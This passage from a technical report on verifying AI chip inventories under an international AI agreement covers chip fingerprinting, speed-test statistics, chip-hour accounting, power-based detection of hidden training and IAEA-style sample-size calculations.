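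The H800 passes the 16-bit test, so detecting it requires a different one. Having two modules exchange data at full speed would show whether their links carry the H100's 900 GB per second or the H800's 400. A double-precision test is simpler because it needs only one chip. Lenovo Press lists the H800 card at 0.8 trillion double-precision operations per second, while NVIDIA lists the H100 card at 26 trillion, about 30 times as many. The module version of the H800 also has reduced double-precision speed. AI training hardly needs double precision, but testing it is an excellent way to tell the two chips apart.

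### Fingerprints

Several measurements together can identify a chip model. *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (2024) shows what such tests might look like. It compares an A100, an H800 and an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, by running small programs that each exercise one part of the chip. The programs measure memory, matrix arithmetic and newer features such as DPX, a set of instructions that Hopper chips carry out in hardware. The H800 card in the study has twice the memory bandwidth of the RTX 4090, at 2,039 GB per second against 1,008, but the RTX 4090 runs at a much higher clock speed. An owner trying to pass one off as the other would have to match both its bandwidth and its clock speed.

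The study was designed to explain how the chips work, so it doesn't measure how often an inspector would mistake one model for another. That omission matters less when two models differ by a factor of 30 than when they differ by a few percent. The nearest published figure is for a different task, in which software described by Ansari distinguished AI training from other computing work with 95 percent accuracy, though only when nobody was trying to fool it.

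If a fingerprint test wrongly flagged one genuine H100 in 20, a sample of 230 honest chips would produce about 12 false alarms. Each would need a slower check, such as a visit or a laboratory test. A fingerprint with that error rate is therefore useful for screening but could not support an accusation. Telling one H100 from another by its timing would be harder, since it would depend on small manufacturing differences. Attestation already identifies individual chips that support it.

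### Stronger chips declared as weaker ones

An owner trying to hide a surplus would declare stronger chips as weaker ones. Each B200 declared as an H100 hides about 1.275 H100-equivalents, so declaring 785 B200s this way would hide about 1,000.

A speed test is much less reliable here. A fast result proves that a chip is fast, but a fast chip can also give a slow result. Data center operators routinely limit the power their chips draw, which can slow them down. NVIDIA describes the H100's limit as configurable up to 700 watts, and *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* treats such limits as a way to save energy. Before drawing any conclusion from a slow result, an inspector would need to know the chip's power limit and have some assurance that nothing else was holding it back.

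A chip that is stronger overall can be weaker in some respects. Lenovo Press lists the B200 at 37 trillion double-precision operations per second, while the H100 module can do 67 trillion using its matrix hardware. A B200 declared as an H100 would therefore fail a double-precision test, however the owner configured it. An H100 declared as an H20 would fail a memory test, because the H20 has more memory and higher bandwidth (4.0 TB per second, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*). The table applies the same reasoning to other pairs.

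| Declared model | Chip actually present | Where the actual chip falls short |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | A100 | 16-bit speed, memory bandwidth, links |
| H100 | H20 | 16-bit speed |
| H100 | H800 | Links, double-precision speed |
| H200 | H100 | Memory capacity and bandwidth |
| H20 | H100 | Memory capacity and bandwidth |
| H100 | B200 | Double-precision speed |
| H100 | H200 | Nowhere |
| A100 | H100 | Nowhere |
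| H20 | H200 | Nowhere |

In the last three rows, the actual chip can match the declared one on every measure, so no test of minimum performance will expose it. Opening the server would reveal an H100 declared as an A100, because the two have different connectors. Attestation might not help with that pair. A genuine A100 cannot respond to an attestation request, so the inspector would learn nothing from getting no response. An H200 declared as an H20 should be able to respond, and the maker's records would show its true model.

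The inspector could also take a few chips away and test them at full power on a trusted machine, where the owner can't control the settings. BIS requires similar laboratory tests before some exports to China. According to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an eligible chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 GB per second. The B200 exceeds both, at 36,000 and 7,700, so a laboratory that ran it without restrictions could easily tell it from an H200.

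IAPS points out that the laboratory requirement also brings the chips into the United States before export, so that the government can charge a 25 percent import tariff on them. The policy is therefore only modest evidence that officials think performance testing is necessary to catch cheating, but it does show that they consider such testing practical for commercial shipments.

Even laboratory tests measure a chip only as the maker configured it. The A100's full design, for example, has 128 processing blocks, some of which are inactive in the standard product. If a maker sells a weaker model by disabling parts of a stronger one, the inspector has to rely on the maker's claim that the owner cannot re-enable them, unless a laboratory takes a few chips apart to check.

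## Understated performance and utilization, and checks by measurement

The tests that separate an H100 from an A100 or an H20 rely on differences of tens of percent. If an owner misstates every chip's speed by only 1 or 2 percent, inspectors will find it harder to detect, because the chips are genuine and each one runs at roughly the declared speed. In the worked example, a misstatement of 1 percent per chip is still enough to reach the target quantity.

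An owner can misstate how fast the chips are, which an inspector can measure during a visit, or what the chips did between visits. The owner might have run them for more hours than declared, or used the declared hours for a different job.

### Variation between chips of one model

Chips of the same model vary in speed. Slight manufacturing differences make some draw more power than others for the same work, and a chip that reaches its power or temperature limit lowers its clock speed. An inspector has to know how large these speed differences are before treating a slow result as a sign of cheating.

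*Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of more than 90 percent of the accelerators in each of five American clusters. The chips were older models such as NVIDIA's V100. Within a cluster, performance varied by 8 percent on average, and by 22 percent for one image-recognition training job. These percentages are the full range of performance, excluding outliers. If performance is normally distributed, a range of 8 percent implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 percent.

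*ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread in clusters at a German computing center that include A100s and H100s. Different units of the same component varied by up to 5 percent between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which again implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 percent. Repeated tests of one unit varied by less than 1 percent. Accelerator memory bandwidth varied by less than 0.05 percent, because reading memory did not push the chips to their power limit. A 2 percent error in declared memory bandwidth would therefore be detectable on a single chip, but arithmetic speed varies much more.

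Larger fleets contain more extreme cases. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) measured more than 20,000 NVIDIA chips in production data centers. The time for a matrix multiplication varied by 1.6 to 14 percent between chips, depending on the hardware and the site. It varied by 1 to 6.5 percent when one chip repeated the same calculation 1,000 times. Among 286,212 H100s working at full load, average clock speeds ranged from about 945 to 1,980 megahertz. In *GEM* (2026), the fastest of 128 NVIDIA L40s served a language model 27.7 percent faster than the slowest, which suggests a standard deviation in speed of 4 to 5 percent.

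A random error of 3 percent is therefore a reasonable assumption for a speed test on H100s, though a carefully run test might have a smaller error.

### Averaging the speeds of many chips

Suppose every chip in the stock is 2 percent slower than declared, and the inspector's speed test has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 percent, including differences between chips and measurement scatter. To keep false alarms to 1 percent, the inspector sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations, or about 7 percent, below the declared speed. A chip that is 2 percent slow will fall below that threshold only if random error lowers its measured speed by another 5 percent. This happens about 5 percent of the time, so testing one chip will usually miss the shortfall.

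Averaging works much better, because random errors in different directions partly cancel. The standard deviation of an average is the standard deviation of one result divided by the square root of the number of chips. For 30 chips it is 0.55 percent, which puts the threshold at 1.3 percent below the declared speed, and a shift of 2 percent will cross it about 91 percent of the time. In general, the number of chips needed is:

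n = ((2.33 + 1.28) × σ / δ)², rounded up

Here σ is the random error and δ is the shift. The 2.33 sets the false-alarm rate at 1 percent, and the 1.28 sets the chance of detection at 90 percent. Detecting a shift of 1 percent, as the worked example requires, takes 118 chips. Thirty chips would be enough for that shift too if the random error were 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent.

The formula does not include the size of the stock because the shift affects every chip. A sample of 30 chips therefore works as well for a stock of one million as for one of 100,000.

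The inspector should use any extra effort to test more chips rather than retest the same ones. Repetition averages out only measurement scatter, which Ujeniya and colleagues found was much smaller than the differences between chips.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

The calculation assumes that the inspector knows exactly what a genuine H100 should score. The maker's rating can be far higher than what a genuine chip achieves. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured about 247 trillion operations per second on an A100 in 16-bit arithmetic, 79 percent of its rated 312 trillion.

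Comparing the results with those of known H100s avoids this problem, but any error in the reference value then affects every comparison. If the reference group also contains 30 chips, the chance of detecting a 2 percent shift falls from 91 to 60 percent. Raising it back to 90 percent requires 59 chips in each group.

Other shared errors don't depend on sample size. The timer might run slow, the reference laboratory might be cooler than the data center, or the two might use different software. In *Green 500*, Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026) describe an example of how such differences can arise at a Swiss cluster, where they ran a standard benchmark on 320 H100s. The cluster reached 11.95 thousand trillion operations per second in the first campaign and 12.31 in the next, a gain of 3 percent. Between the campaigns, the supplier had replaced faulty thermal pads, which carry heat away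 from the chips, and the staff had updated the operating system and drivers. An inspector who judged the earlier result by the later standard would have found a bias defect in an accurately declared inventory.

If the shared error has a standard deviation of 1 percent, the average of n chips has a standard deviation of:

√(3² / n + 1²) percent

Testing more chips shrinks the 3² / n term but does not change the 1² term. The table shows the chance of detecting a 2 percent shift, with the threshold set in each case to give a 1 percent false alarm rate.

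| Chips tested | Random error only | With a 1% shared error as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 41% | 19% |
| 30 | 91% | 28% |
| 100 | More than 99% | 34% |
| 100,000 | More than 99% | 37% |

Even if the inspector tested the entire stock, they would be more likely to miss the shift than to find it. With that shared error, the smallest shift an inspector could detect 90 percent of the time is 3.6 percent. The best remedy is to make the conditions identical. An inspector could bring sealed reference modules and run them in the owner's servers on the same day, with the same program and power limit.

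### Chips that run faster than declared

Averaging does little to expose understated speed, because lowering the power limit, which takes one software setting, slows every chip in the sample. On the Swiss cluster, Richart and colleagues lowered each chip's power limit from 700 to 500 watts and lost only 2.4 percent of performance.

An owner can understate performance by a larger amount just as easily. A limit of 350 watts cut performance by 26 percent, so an owner who declared the chips' performance at that limit and later raised it to 700 watts would gain 35 percent more performance than declared. For a stock of 100,000 chips, that gain is far more than the 1,000 H100-equivalents that inspectors are trying to detect.

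The simplest solution is to leave power settings out of the inventory. If the inventory gives each chip's speed at full power, the owner gains nothing by running a chip slowly in front of an inspector, because the inspector would treat the result as a shortfall. How hard the owner runs the chips is then a question of utilization.

### A chip-hour account

Nuclear inspectors check a bulk plant's books with a material balance. They take the stock at the start of a period, add what arrived, and subtract what left and what remains at the end. Anything left over is "material unaccounted for". Nobody can store an hour of a chip's time, so the equivalent for chips is simpler:

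unaccounted hours = hours available − hours of declared work − hours idle or out of service

In a year, 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours. One percent of that is 8.76 million chip-hours, equivalent to 1,000 chips running all year. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier for training, those hours are enough for about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, 12 times the draft treaty's limit for a training run.

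Several proposals take this approach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes data centers that keep a registry of their chips' activities, let outsiders verify it, and then show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists counting active chip-hours as one option for such accounting. Some of the records already exist because cloud companies log chip-hours for billing. Ansari considers these logs usable now but notes that each covers only one company's customers and that they omit chips that owners run for themselves.

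Counting hours avoids a problem with counting operations. Training programs often repeat calculations to save memory, which can add about a third to the number of operations without changing the result. Two honest reports of the same job could therefore give the same hours but very different operation counts, depending on whether they include the repeated calculations.

The uncertainty in an account limits how small a loss inspectors can detect. If the total has a standard deviation of 2 percent, or 17.5 million chip-hours, a loss of 1 percent is only half a standard deviation. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, inspectors would detect that loss about 3 percent of the time. They would have a 90 percent chance of detecting a loss of 7.2 percent, equal to 7,200 chips working all year. To have the same chance of detecting a loss equal to 1,000 chips, they would have to reduce the standard deviation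 to 0.28 percent.

The likely errors are shared across chips, such as a meter that reads high or a wrong assumption about how long a declared job should take. Averaging does not remove a shared error, so if every chip's figure is 2 percent too high, the total is too. If each figure were off by 2 percent independently of the others, the total for 100,000 chips would be accurate to 0.006 percent.

Closing the account more often makes short, concentrated violations easier to detect. An owner who put all 100,000 chips on a secret job for three and a half days would use about 1 percent of the year's hours but 12 percent of a month's, which is six standard deviations. But if the owner instead used every chip secretly for 14 minutes a day, the gap would be 1 percent in both monthly and yearly accounts. To detect this, inspectors would have to observe what the chips do from minute to minute.

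### Power meters and total work

An inspector can measure a data center's energy use with a meter clamped onto its supply cables, without trusting any of the owner's equipment. Every operation takes energy, so the energy used limits how much work the chips could have done. The limit is loose because the energy per operation varies. Kimpson and colleagues found that it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule on the A100, depending mostly on the number format. Even within 16-bit arithmetic, it varied by a factor of two.

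One analysis calculates how much hidden work a power reading cannot rule out, as a share of the machine's capacity in its declared number format. Hidden work must fit into the time that declared work leaves free, and total energy must stay within the range that honest work could explain. As declared work increases, the energy limit loosens and the time limit tightens. The two limits are equal when declared work takes up 42 percent of capacity. Hidden work can then use the other 58 percent of the time, in a format twice as fast, which comes to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity.

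This is an upper bound, and possibly no real schedule can reach it. But in a test of pairs of runs that used the same total energy, undeclared work in the dishonest runs used as much as 41 percent of a machine's capacity. The bound counts capacity at the rated speed, so an ordinary training job at 40 percent utilization is close to the worst case, where a meter gives inspectors the least information.

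Inspectors could lower the bound from 1.16 to 0.34 by re-running the declared work to measure its energy use, but only if they also knew the chips' clock speed, which no method they could deploy today can determine. Further assumptions about what kind of work an owner would hide and how much power the chips use apart from computing lower the bound to 0.059. These figures come from single A100s, and how to extend them to a whole facility is an open question. If the 0.059 bound held for 100,000 chips, an owner could still hide up to 5,900 chips' worth of work, nearly six times the target quantity.

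A real meter adds its own errors. Kimpson and colleagues read energy from a counter on the chip, and their results agreed to within 2 to 3 percent across A100s of the same model. In the Swiss cluster, the power units in the racks averaged 274 kilowatts in one campaign, and separate meters on the supply rails averaged 292 kilowatts in the next. Richart and colleagues attribute part of the difference to cooling fans and network equipment that only the separate meters covered. Inspectors and the owner therefore have to agree on which equipment the meter covers before they can dispute a difference of 1 percent.

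### Power patterns and the kind of work

Changes in power draw over time are better evidence of the kind of work than total energy is. In large training runs, all the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls regularly. Serving a finished model to users does not produce this regular pattern.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulated data centers, it flagged at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with 1 percent false alarms, if the meter took at least two readings a second. An owner who made the rhythm extremely irregular could avoid detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but inspectors would still catch at least 87 percent of such runs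 over a full day. In small-scale experiments, the irregularity increased the computing needed for training by 93 to 267 percent.

Those results apply to a site where one training run dominates the power draw. The simulated data centers' normal load included smaller background training jobs, so inspectors using this method would probably miss a secret job on 1 percent of the chips. To detect it, they would have to measure individual chips or servers.

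Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. The researchers then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference. The classifier caught only 48 to 88 percent of cases with the hardest disguise, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power when a program updates the model's parameters raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

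A classifier of this kind has to learn from examples of forbidden work, so it may miss a disguise that nobody thought of. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained a detector only on an H200's declared work (serving one small model and sitting idle) and had it flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In continuous use, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. Some episodes lasted only about five seconds, so 14 minutes a day on a monitored chip should be easy to find.

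The main weakness is the recording of declared work. If the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the detector may treat training as normal and fail to flag it later. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and later run known training jobs, including ones that closely resemble declared work, to confirm that the alarm still works. An alarm shows only that the chip ran an undeclared program, which could be harmless.

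False alarms would be a serious problem in a large stock. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, nearly all of it idle time. The test was too short to give a reliable rate, but at that rate 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need a much lower rate or a quick automatic second check.

Monitoring only a sample of chips would cut the number of alarms, but a probe clamped to a cable is visible for months, so the owner can run secret work on other chips. A visiting inspector avoids this problem when sampling at random, because the owner cannot know beforehand which items the inspector will choose. To conceal which servers are monitored, inspectors could put identical sealed housings on every server and working probes in a random few, provided that the owner cannot tell which housings contain probes.

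### Network taps and on-chip counters

A network tap copies the data that chips send each other, so inspectors can compare it with the declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that owners could add taps to existing chips, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. Proving from the captured data that a cluster ran only the declared job is an unsolved problem, according to the paper. Taps therefore have no accuracy figures comparable to those for power measurements.

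Limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips is a cruder use of the network, but it looks more practical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes such a limit and gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. If such a group writes 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second at four bytes each, it needs to send out only 0.4 MB per second. To train a model of 100 billion parameters together with other groups, it would have to exchange updates of about 200,000 MB, and each exchange would take nearly six days at that rate. Compression would shorten that time, so the limit needs a generous margin. The limit would not prevent secret work that fits on 128 chips, which is enough to matter if the target quantity is small.

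The counters already inside the chips are the cheapest instruments. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, Rahman and Tajdari used counter readings to identify disguised training with an average accuracy of 98.2 percent across 20 kinds of disguise, and 42.6 percent for the hardest. The larger problem, which a better classifier would not solve, is that the owner controls the software that reports the readings and could replay those from a permitted job while running a secret one.

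Chipmakers could build counters that are harder to falsify. Ansari describes one design in which 10,000 small security blocks on each chip count down a licensed allowance of computation. Together they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area. By an estimate he cites, such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so they would not help with existing stocks.

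### Re-running declared work

None of these measurements proves that the declared work took place. An owner could report a permitted job that never ran and use the chips for something else during those hours. To check, inspectors can re-run some of the declared work and see whether they get the same result in the same time. A job that used thousands of chips is too large to repeat in full, so the owner would save copies of the model at intervals, and the inspectors would repeat the steps between two of the copies.

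Re-running a small random sample of the work declared in the yearly account can detect invented entries. If 1 percent of the account's 5.2 million chip-weeks are invented, a random sample of about 230 chip-weeks has a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. Re-running that sample would take less than 0.005 percent of the year's chip-hours, and a cluster of 230 chips could do it in a week.

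It is hard to find a place to re-run the work, because the owner will not put valuable models and data on a rival's computers and the inspectors will not trust the owner's. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for a data center that both sides trust, but acknowledges that this would be hard to achieve. An owner might also write code designed to pass a partial re-run, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists tests for such code as research still to be done.

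An owner who exaggerates the length of every job by 1 percent is much harder to catch than one who invents jobs. The inspectors would have to time each re-run, and with a random error of 3 percent they would need 118 re-runs. They would also have to account for an error common to all the re-runs, because the trusted cluster may have different cooling, software or even chips. If that shared error were 1 percent, no number of re-runs could distinguish it from the owner's exaggeration.

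### Hidden use as an item defect

Hidden use does not always fit the three levels of defect. If the owner does secret work during hours declared as idle, the chip has done more work than its entry shows, which is a surplus.

A deficit appears when the owner invents or exaggerates permitted work to cover the secret hours. Inspectors can grade these entries like any other items. An invented job is a gross defect, a real job declared at twice its true length is a partial defect, and one overstated by 1 percent is a bias defect. The three levels therefore apply to utilization only within the separate declaration of work.

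Taking a larger sample does not make the yearly total more accurate, so the total needs its own evaluation. Nuclear inspectors likewise evaluate a plant's material balance separately from their checks on individual drums. At 2 percent uncertainty, a chip-hour balance could reliably reveal the misuse of about 7,000 chips in 100,000, so it is useful for detecting large violations. To find the secret use of 1,000 chips, inspectors would have to rely on monitors attached to individual chips and on re-running declared work.

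## Sample sizes for each kind of defect

A sample of about 230 was needed both for chips sent in at short notice and for re-runs of declared work. In both cases, 1 percent of the items were false, and the inspector wanted a 90 percent chance of drawing at least one false item. The IAEA's sample-size formula, which produces this number, gives far smaller samples when many chips are each slightly short and far larger samples when M is small.

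### Deriving the formula

Suppose a stock contains N chips, D of them falsified, and an inspector draws n chips at random. The easiest way to find the chance of missing every falsified chip is to follow them one at a time. The inspector leaves N − n chips untouched, so the first falsified chip escapes with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, it takes up one of the untouched places, and the second falsified chip has only N − n − 1 such places among the remaining N − 1. Its chance of escaping is slightly lower. Continuing through all D chips gives the exact probability of missing everything:

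(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − D + 1)/(N − D + 1)

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution, and it applies to any draw in which nothing goes back into the pool. Solving it for n is awkward when D is 1,000, so the IAEA uses an approximation. One way to reach it is to treat all D fractions as equal to the first. The probability of missing everything is then (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β, the chance of a miss that the inspector will accept, and rearranging gives:

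n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

The later fractions are all smaller than the first, so the shortcut slightly overstates the chance of a miss and never gives too small a sample. With one falsified item, the shortcut is exact. For ten drums with one falsified and a β of 0.5, the formula gives a sample of five drums, as in the earlier example.

When D is large and β is 0.1, n is close to 2.3 × N / D. A sample of that size contains 2.3 falsified chips on average, which gives it a 10 percent chance of containing none. Inspectors therefore have to check a share of about 2.3 / D of the stock, however large the stock is.

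### Results for the worked example

The table applies the formula to 100,000 declared H100s, with M at 1,000 H100-equivalents and β at 0.1. The values of r and D for substituted chips were calculated earlier from the makers' speed ratings. The last column gives the smallest sample that reaches 90 percent under the exact distribution.

| How the owner falsifies the stock | r | D | n by the formula | Exact minimum |
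|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chips missing | 1 | 1,000 | 230 | 229 |
| H20s in place of H100s | 0.85 | 1,176 | 196 | 195 |
| A100s in place of H100s | 0.68 | 1,461 | 158 | 157 |
| H100 PCIe cards in place of modules | 0.24 | 4,247 | 55 | 54 |
| Chips 2 percent short | 0.02 | 50,000 | 5 | 4 |

In the last row, half the stock is falsified. Three draws would miss every falsified chip 12.5 percent of the time and four draws would do so 6 percent of the time, so four are enough.

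As with the drums of uranium oxide, detecting smaller defects takes fewer but more accurate measurements. To hide the same total, an owner who takes 2 percent from each chip has to falsify 50 times as many chips as one who removes whole chips. An inspector therefore needs to sample only a few chips, but recognizing the shortfall takes an instrument that many sites may not have.

Nuclear inspectors face the same trade-off. Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981), in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, studied plants that turn low-enriched uranium into reactor fuel. They concluded that inspectors could meet a 95 percent goal for gross defects if they had the staff for enough yes-or-no tests. For partial and bias defects, inspectors could detect diversion that happened before workers loaded the fuel pellets into rods, though perhaps with less than the planned probability.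 They probably could not detect later diversion without additional measures such as surveillance.

The choice of M affects n more than anything in the table does. n rises to 13,404 if M is 16 H100s, the smallest candidate discussed earlier, and falls to 24 if M is 10,000. CNAS estimates that a mailed-in check costs about $200, excluding fixed costs, and takes under ten minutes of staff time. At those rates, 230 checks would cost $46,000 and take one person less than a week, while 13,404 would cost $2.7 million and take more than a year.

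Stronger chips also require a larger n, because fewer missing chips are enough to reach M. For B200s, 440 are enough, so n would be 522 in a stock of 100,000 and 230 again in a stock of 44,000.

Raising the detection probability takes relatively few extra checks. For 1,000 missing chips, the IAEA's low, medium and high detection levels of 20, 50 and 90 percent require 23, 70 and 230 checks. Going from 90 to 99 percent doubles the sample to 460, because each additional 230 checks cuts the chance of a miss by a factor of ten.

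A sample of 230 gives inspectors little information about how many chips are missing. If one of the 230 is missing, the 95 percent confidence interval for the number missing from the whole stock is about 10 to about 2,400. The IAEA therefore has follow-up plans, in which inspectors draw another sample after finding a defect.

These sample sizes require a random draw. The IAEA also lists systematic sampling, in which inspectors take items at a fixed interval, but this can fail with chips. Suppose an inspector takes every 434th H100 from a list ordered by server, for a sample of about 230. Because each server holds eight modules and 434 is even, the sample will contain either only odd-numbered modules or only even-numbered ones. An owner who removed only odd-numbered modules would have a 50 percent chance of avoiding detection.

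### Checks that miss some fakes

These results hold only if the inspector recognizes every falsified chip in the sample. If the identification probability is q, a particular falsified chip escapes with probability 1 − qn/N, and the same steps as before give:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)) / q

If the check recognizes one fake in ten, the inspector needs to sample about 2,300 chips instead of 230. With a sample of 230, the probability of detecting at least one fake is about 21 percent. If every fake passes the check, as the replicas in the Super Micro case allegedly did, q is zero and the inspector will detect none of them, whatever the sample size.

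When M is small, a weak check can make a 90 percent detection probability impossible to reach in one pass. With 16 missing chips and q at 0.1, the formula gives a sample size of about 134,000 chips, which is more than the entire stock of 100,000. Checking the entire stock once would give a detection probability of 81 percent. To reach 90 percent, inspectors would have to check it again with a method that fails for different reasons, or use a better method.

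The calculation also assumes that the check succeeds or fails independently on each fake. That is reasonable when a tired inspector overlooks one label in ten, but not when there are 1,000 identical replicas, because if one passes the test, the rest probably will too. If an inspector is only 80 percent sure that a test can expose a certain kind of replica, the detection probability cannot exceed 80 percent, whatever the sample size. Using two unrelated tests on some of the chips would improve detection more than sampling more chips.

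The 2 percent shortfall shows how much q can matter. The speed test in the previous section recognizes a chip that is 2 percent slow only about 5 percent of the time, so five tests give a detection probability of about 12 percent instead of 90. To reach 90 percent by judging chips one by one, the inspector would need about 95 tests. But each test has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, so 95 tests of an honest stock would produce at least one about 60 percent of the time.

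Averaging the results, as the previous section did, works better. If an owner makes half the chips 2 percent slower, the average falls by 1 percent. About 120 tests are enough to detect that drop with 90 percent probability while keeping the chance of a false alarm for the whole sample at 1 percent. The same applies to nuclear inspections. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests* explains that the IAEA's plans assume inspectors compare each item with a threshold separately. It examines adding a statistic that combines the differences across a stratum, because this is better at detecting bias defects.

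The five tests given by the formula are enough if the measurement is sufficiently accurate. With a measurement error of 0.5 percent, the inspector would recognize a 2 percent shortfall about 95 percent of the time, and five tests would give a detection probability of 96 percent. Memory bandwidth is consistent enough between genuine chips to allow this accuracy, but arithmetic speed varies too much.

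### Dividing a sample among cheap and precise checks

An inspector does not know in advance which kind of defect to look for. Only small shortfalls require the most precise test, and a small sample is enough to detect them, so giving that test to all 230 chips would be safe but wasteful.

The IAEA uses a nested plan, which divides the total sample among two or three methods so that inspectors make as few of the most precise measurements as possible. An optimized plan instead starts from the number of checks of each kind that inspectors have time for. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) considers a case with three instruments. Two of them image the faint light that spent fuel gives off under water. The IAEA has approved both for gross-defect checks, which confirm that spent fuel is present.

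Suppose the inspector of the 100,000 H100s has three tests. A quick test takes a minute and reliably detects any chip with less than half its declared power, which covers empty slots, replicas, H20s and A100s. Careful timing has a random error of 3 percent, so by the IAEA manual's rule of thumb it detects shortfalls above four times that, or 12 percent. A side-by-side comparison with reference modules detects somewhat smaller shortfalls.

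For each test, the inspector asks how an owner would pass the quicker tests while falsifying as few chips as possible. Every falsified chip must keep about half its power to pass the quick test, so the owner needs 2,000 of them. If the chips must also pass careful timing, the owner needs 8,334, because each can lack at most 12 percent of its power.

| Test | Largest r that the cheaper tests miss | D | Chips that need this test or a better one |
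|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test | 1 | 1,000 | 230 |
| Careful timing | 0.5 | 2,000 | 116 |
| Comparison with reference modules | 0.12 | 8,334 | 28 |

The tests that detect smaller defects also detect larger ones, so no chip needs more than one test. Of the 230 chips, the inspector uses the comparison on 28, careful timing on 88, and the quick test on the remaining 114. The inspector must assign the tests at random, and the owner must not learn the assignments beforehand.

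An owner might hope to escape by mixing methods, for example by removing 500 chips and replacing another 1,000 with chips of half the power. This does not help. The inspector would catch any missing chip in the sample of 230 and any half-power chip among the 116, so the chance of missing everything is:

(1 − 230/100,000)^500 × (1 − 116/100,000)^1,000 = 0.099

That is still just under 10 percent. The plan still works because a chip with twice as much hidden computing power is at least about twice as likely to get a test that exposes it.

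Shortfalls too small for any of the three tests can be detected by averaging many measurements. The plan already produces 116 careful measurements, including the comparisons, and 118 are enough to detect an average shift of 1 percent if the measurements share no common error, as shown in the previous section. Two more timings would therefore cover bias defects with almost no extra work.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar approach for identity, in which inspectors screen chips by serial number and confirm by attestation. Their approach differs in using the stronger check to confirm the weaker one. If inspectors attested only the chips whose labels looked wrong, they would never attest a chip with a well-copied label, so they also need to attest some of the chips that pass the screen.

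### Strata of mixed models

Real items can contain very different amounts of material, although the formula assumes equal amounts. Reardon and colleagues' model of a small fuel plant includes 20 cylinders that each contain 1,450 kg of uranium and 2,016 fuel rods that each contain 2.9 kg. Inspectors must be able to detect the diversion of 2,500 kg, which would take 2 cylinders or 863 rods. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the formula calls for checking 16 of the 20 cylinders but only 7 of the 2,016 rods.

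The same happens on a smaller scale with chips. In the earlier example of a stock that is half H100s and half chips with one-fifth of their power, an inspector who uses the average draws 139 chips from the combined list. If the owner removes only H100s, the chance of detecting the removal is 75 percent.

The inspector can fix this without checking any more chips. Treating the two models as separate strata, and using the full M of 1,000 for each, gives:

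- 50,000 H100s, D = 1,000, n = 115
- 50,000 weaker chips, D = 5,000, n = 24

The total is again 139, but the detection probability is now 90 percent whichever model the owner removes. That probability also holds for a mixture of the two models, for the same reason as in the nested plan.

An inspector should therefore sample each model roughly in proportion to its total computing power.

### Sampling by site, server and chip

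A simple random sample is drawn without regard to where the chips are. If the 100,000 H100s are spread evenly over 20 sites, inspectors who check 230 chips at random will have to visit all 20 sites and check about 11 or 12 chips at each. They would rather visit a few sites and check more chips at each. Whether they can do this without being less likely to detect a diversion depends on how the owner has distributed the missing chips.

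Suppose inspectors pick 5 of the 20 sites at random and check 46 chips at each, which is 230 in total. If the owner took 50 chips from every site, 1 percent of the chips are missing at each, and the inspectors have about a 90 percent chance of finding a gap. If the owner took all 1,000 from one site, a fifth of that site's chips are missing, and the inspectors will almost certainly notice if they go there. But they have only a 25 percent chance of going there, and they would have to visit 18 sites to raise that to 90 percent.

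Concentrating a diversion is also easier than spreading it across sites, since it takes fewer staff and trucks. Inspectors who plan to visit only some sites have to assume that the owner will concentrate it.

Repeated visits help if the owner cannot predict them. Picking 5 sites at random every quarter gives each site a 68 percent chance of at least one visit in a year. Visiting each site exactly once would raise that to 100 percent, but the owner would know that a site already visited would not be visited again that year. Plant-health inspectors use a comparable scheme called "skip-lot" sampling, in which they leave out some lots and inspect the others with consistent intensity. A sampling manual published by NAPPO, the North American plant protection body, covers this method.

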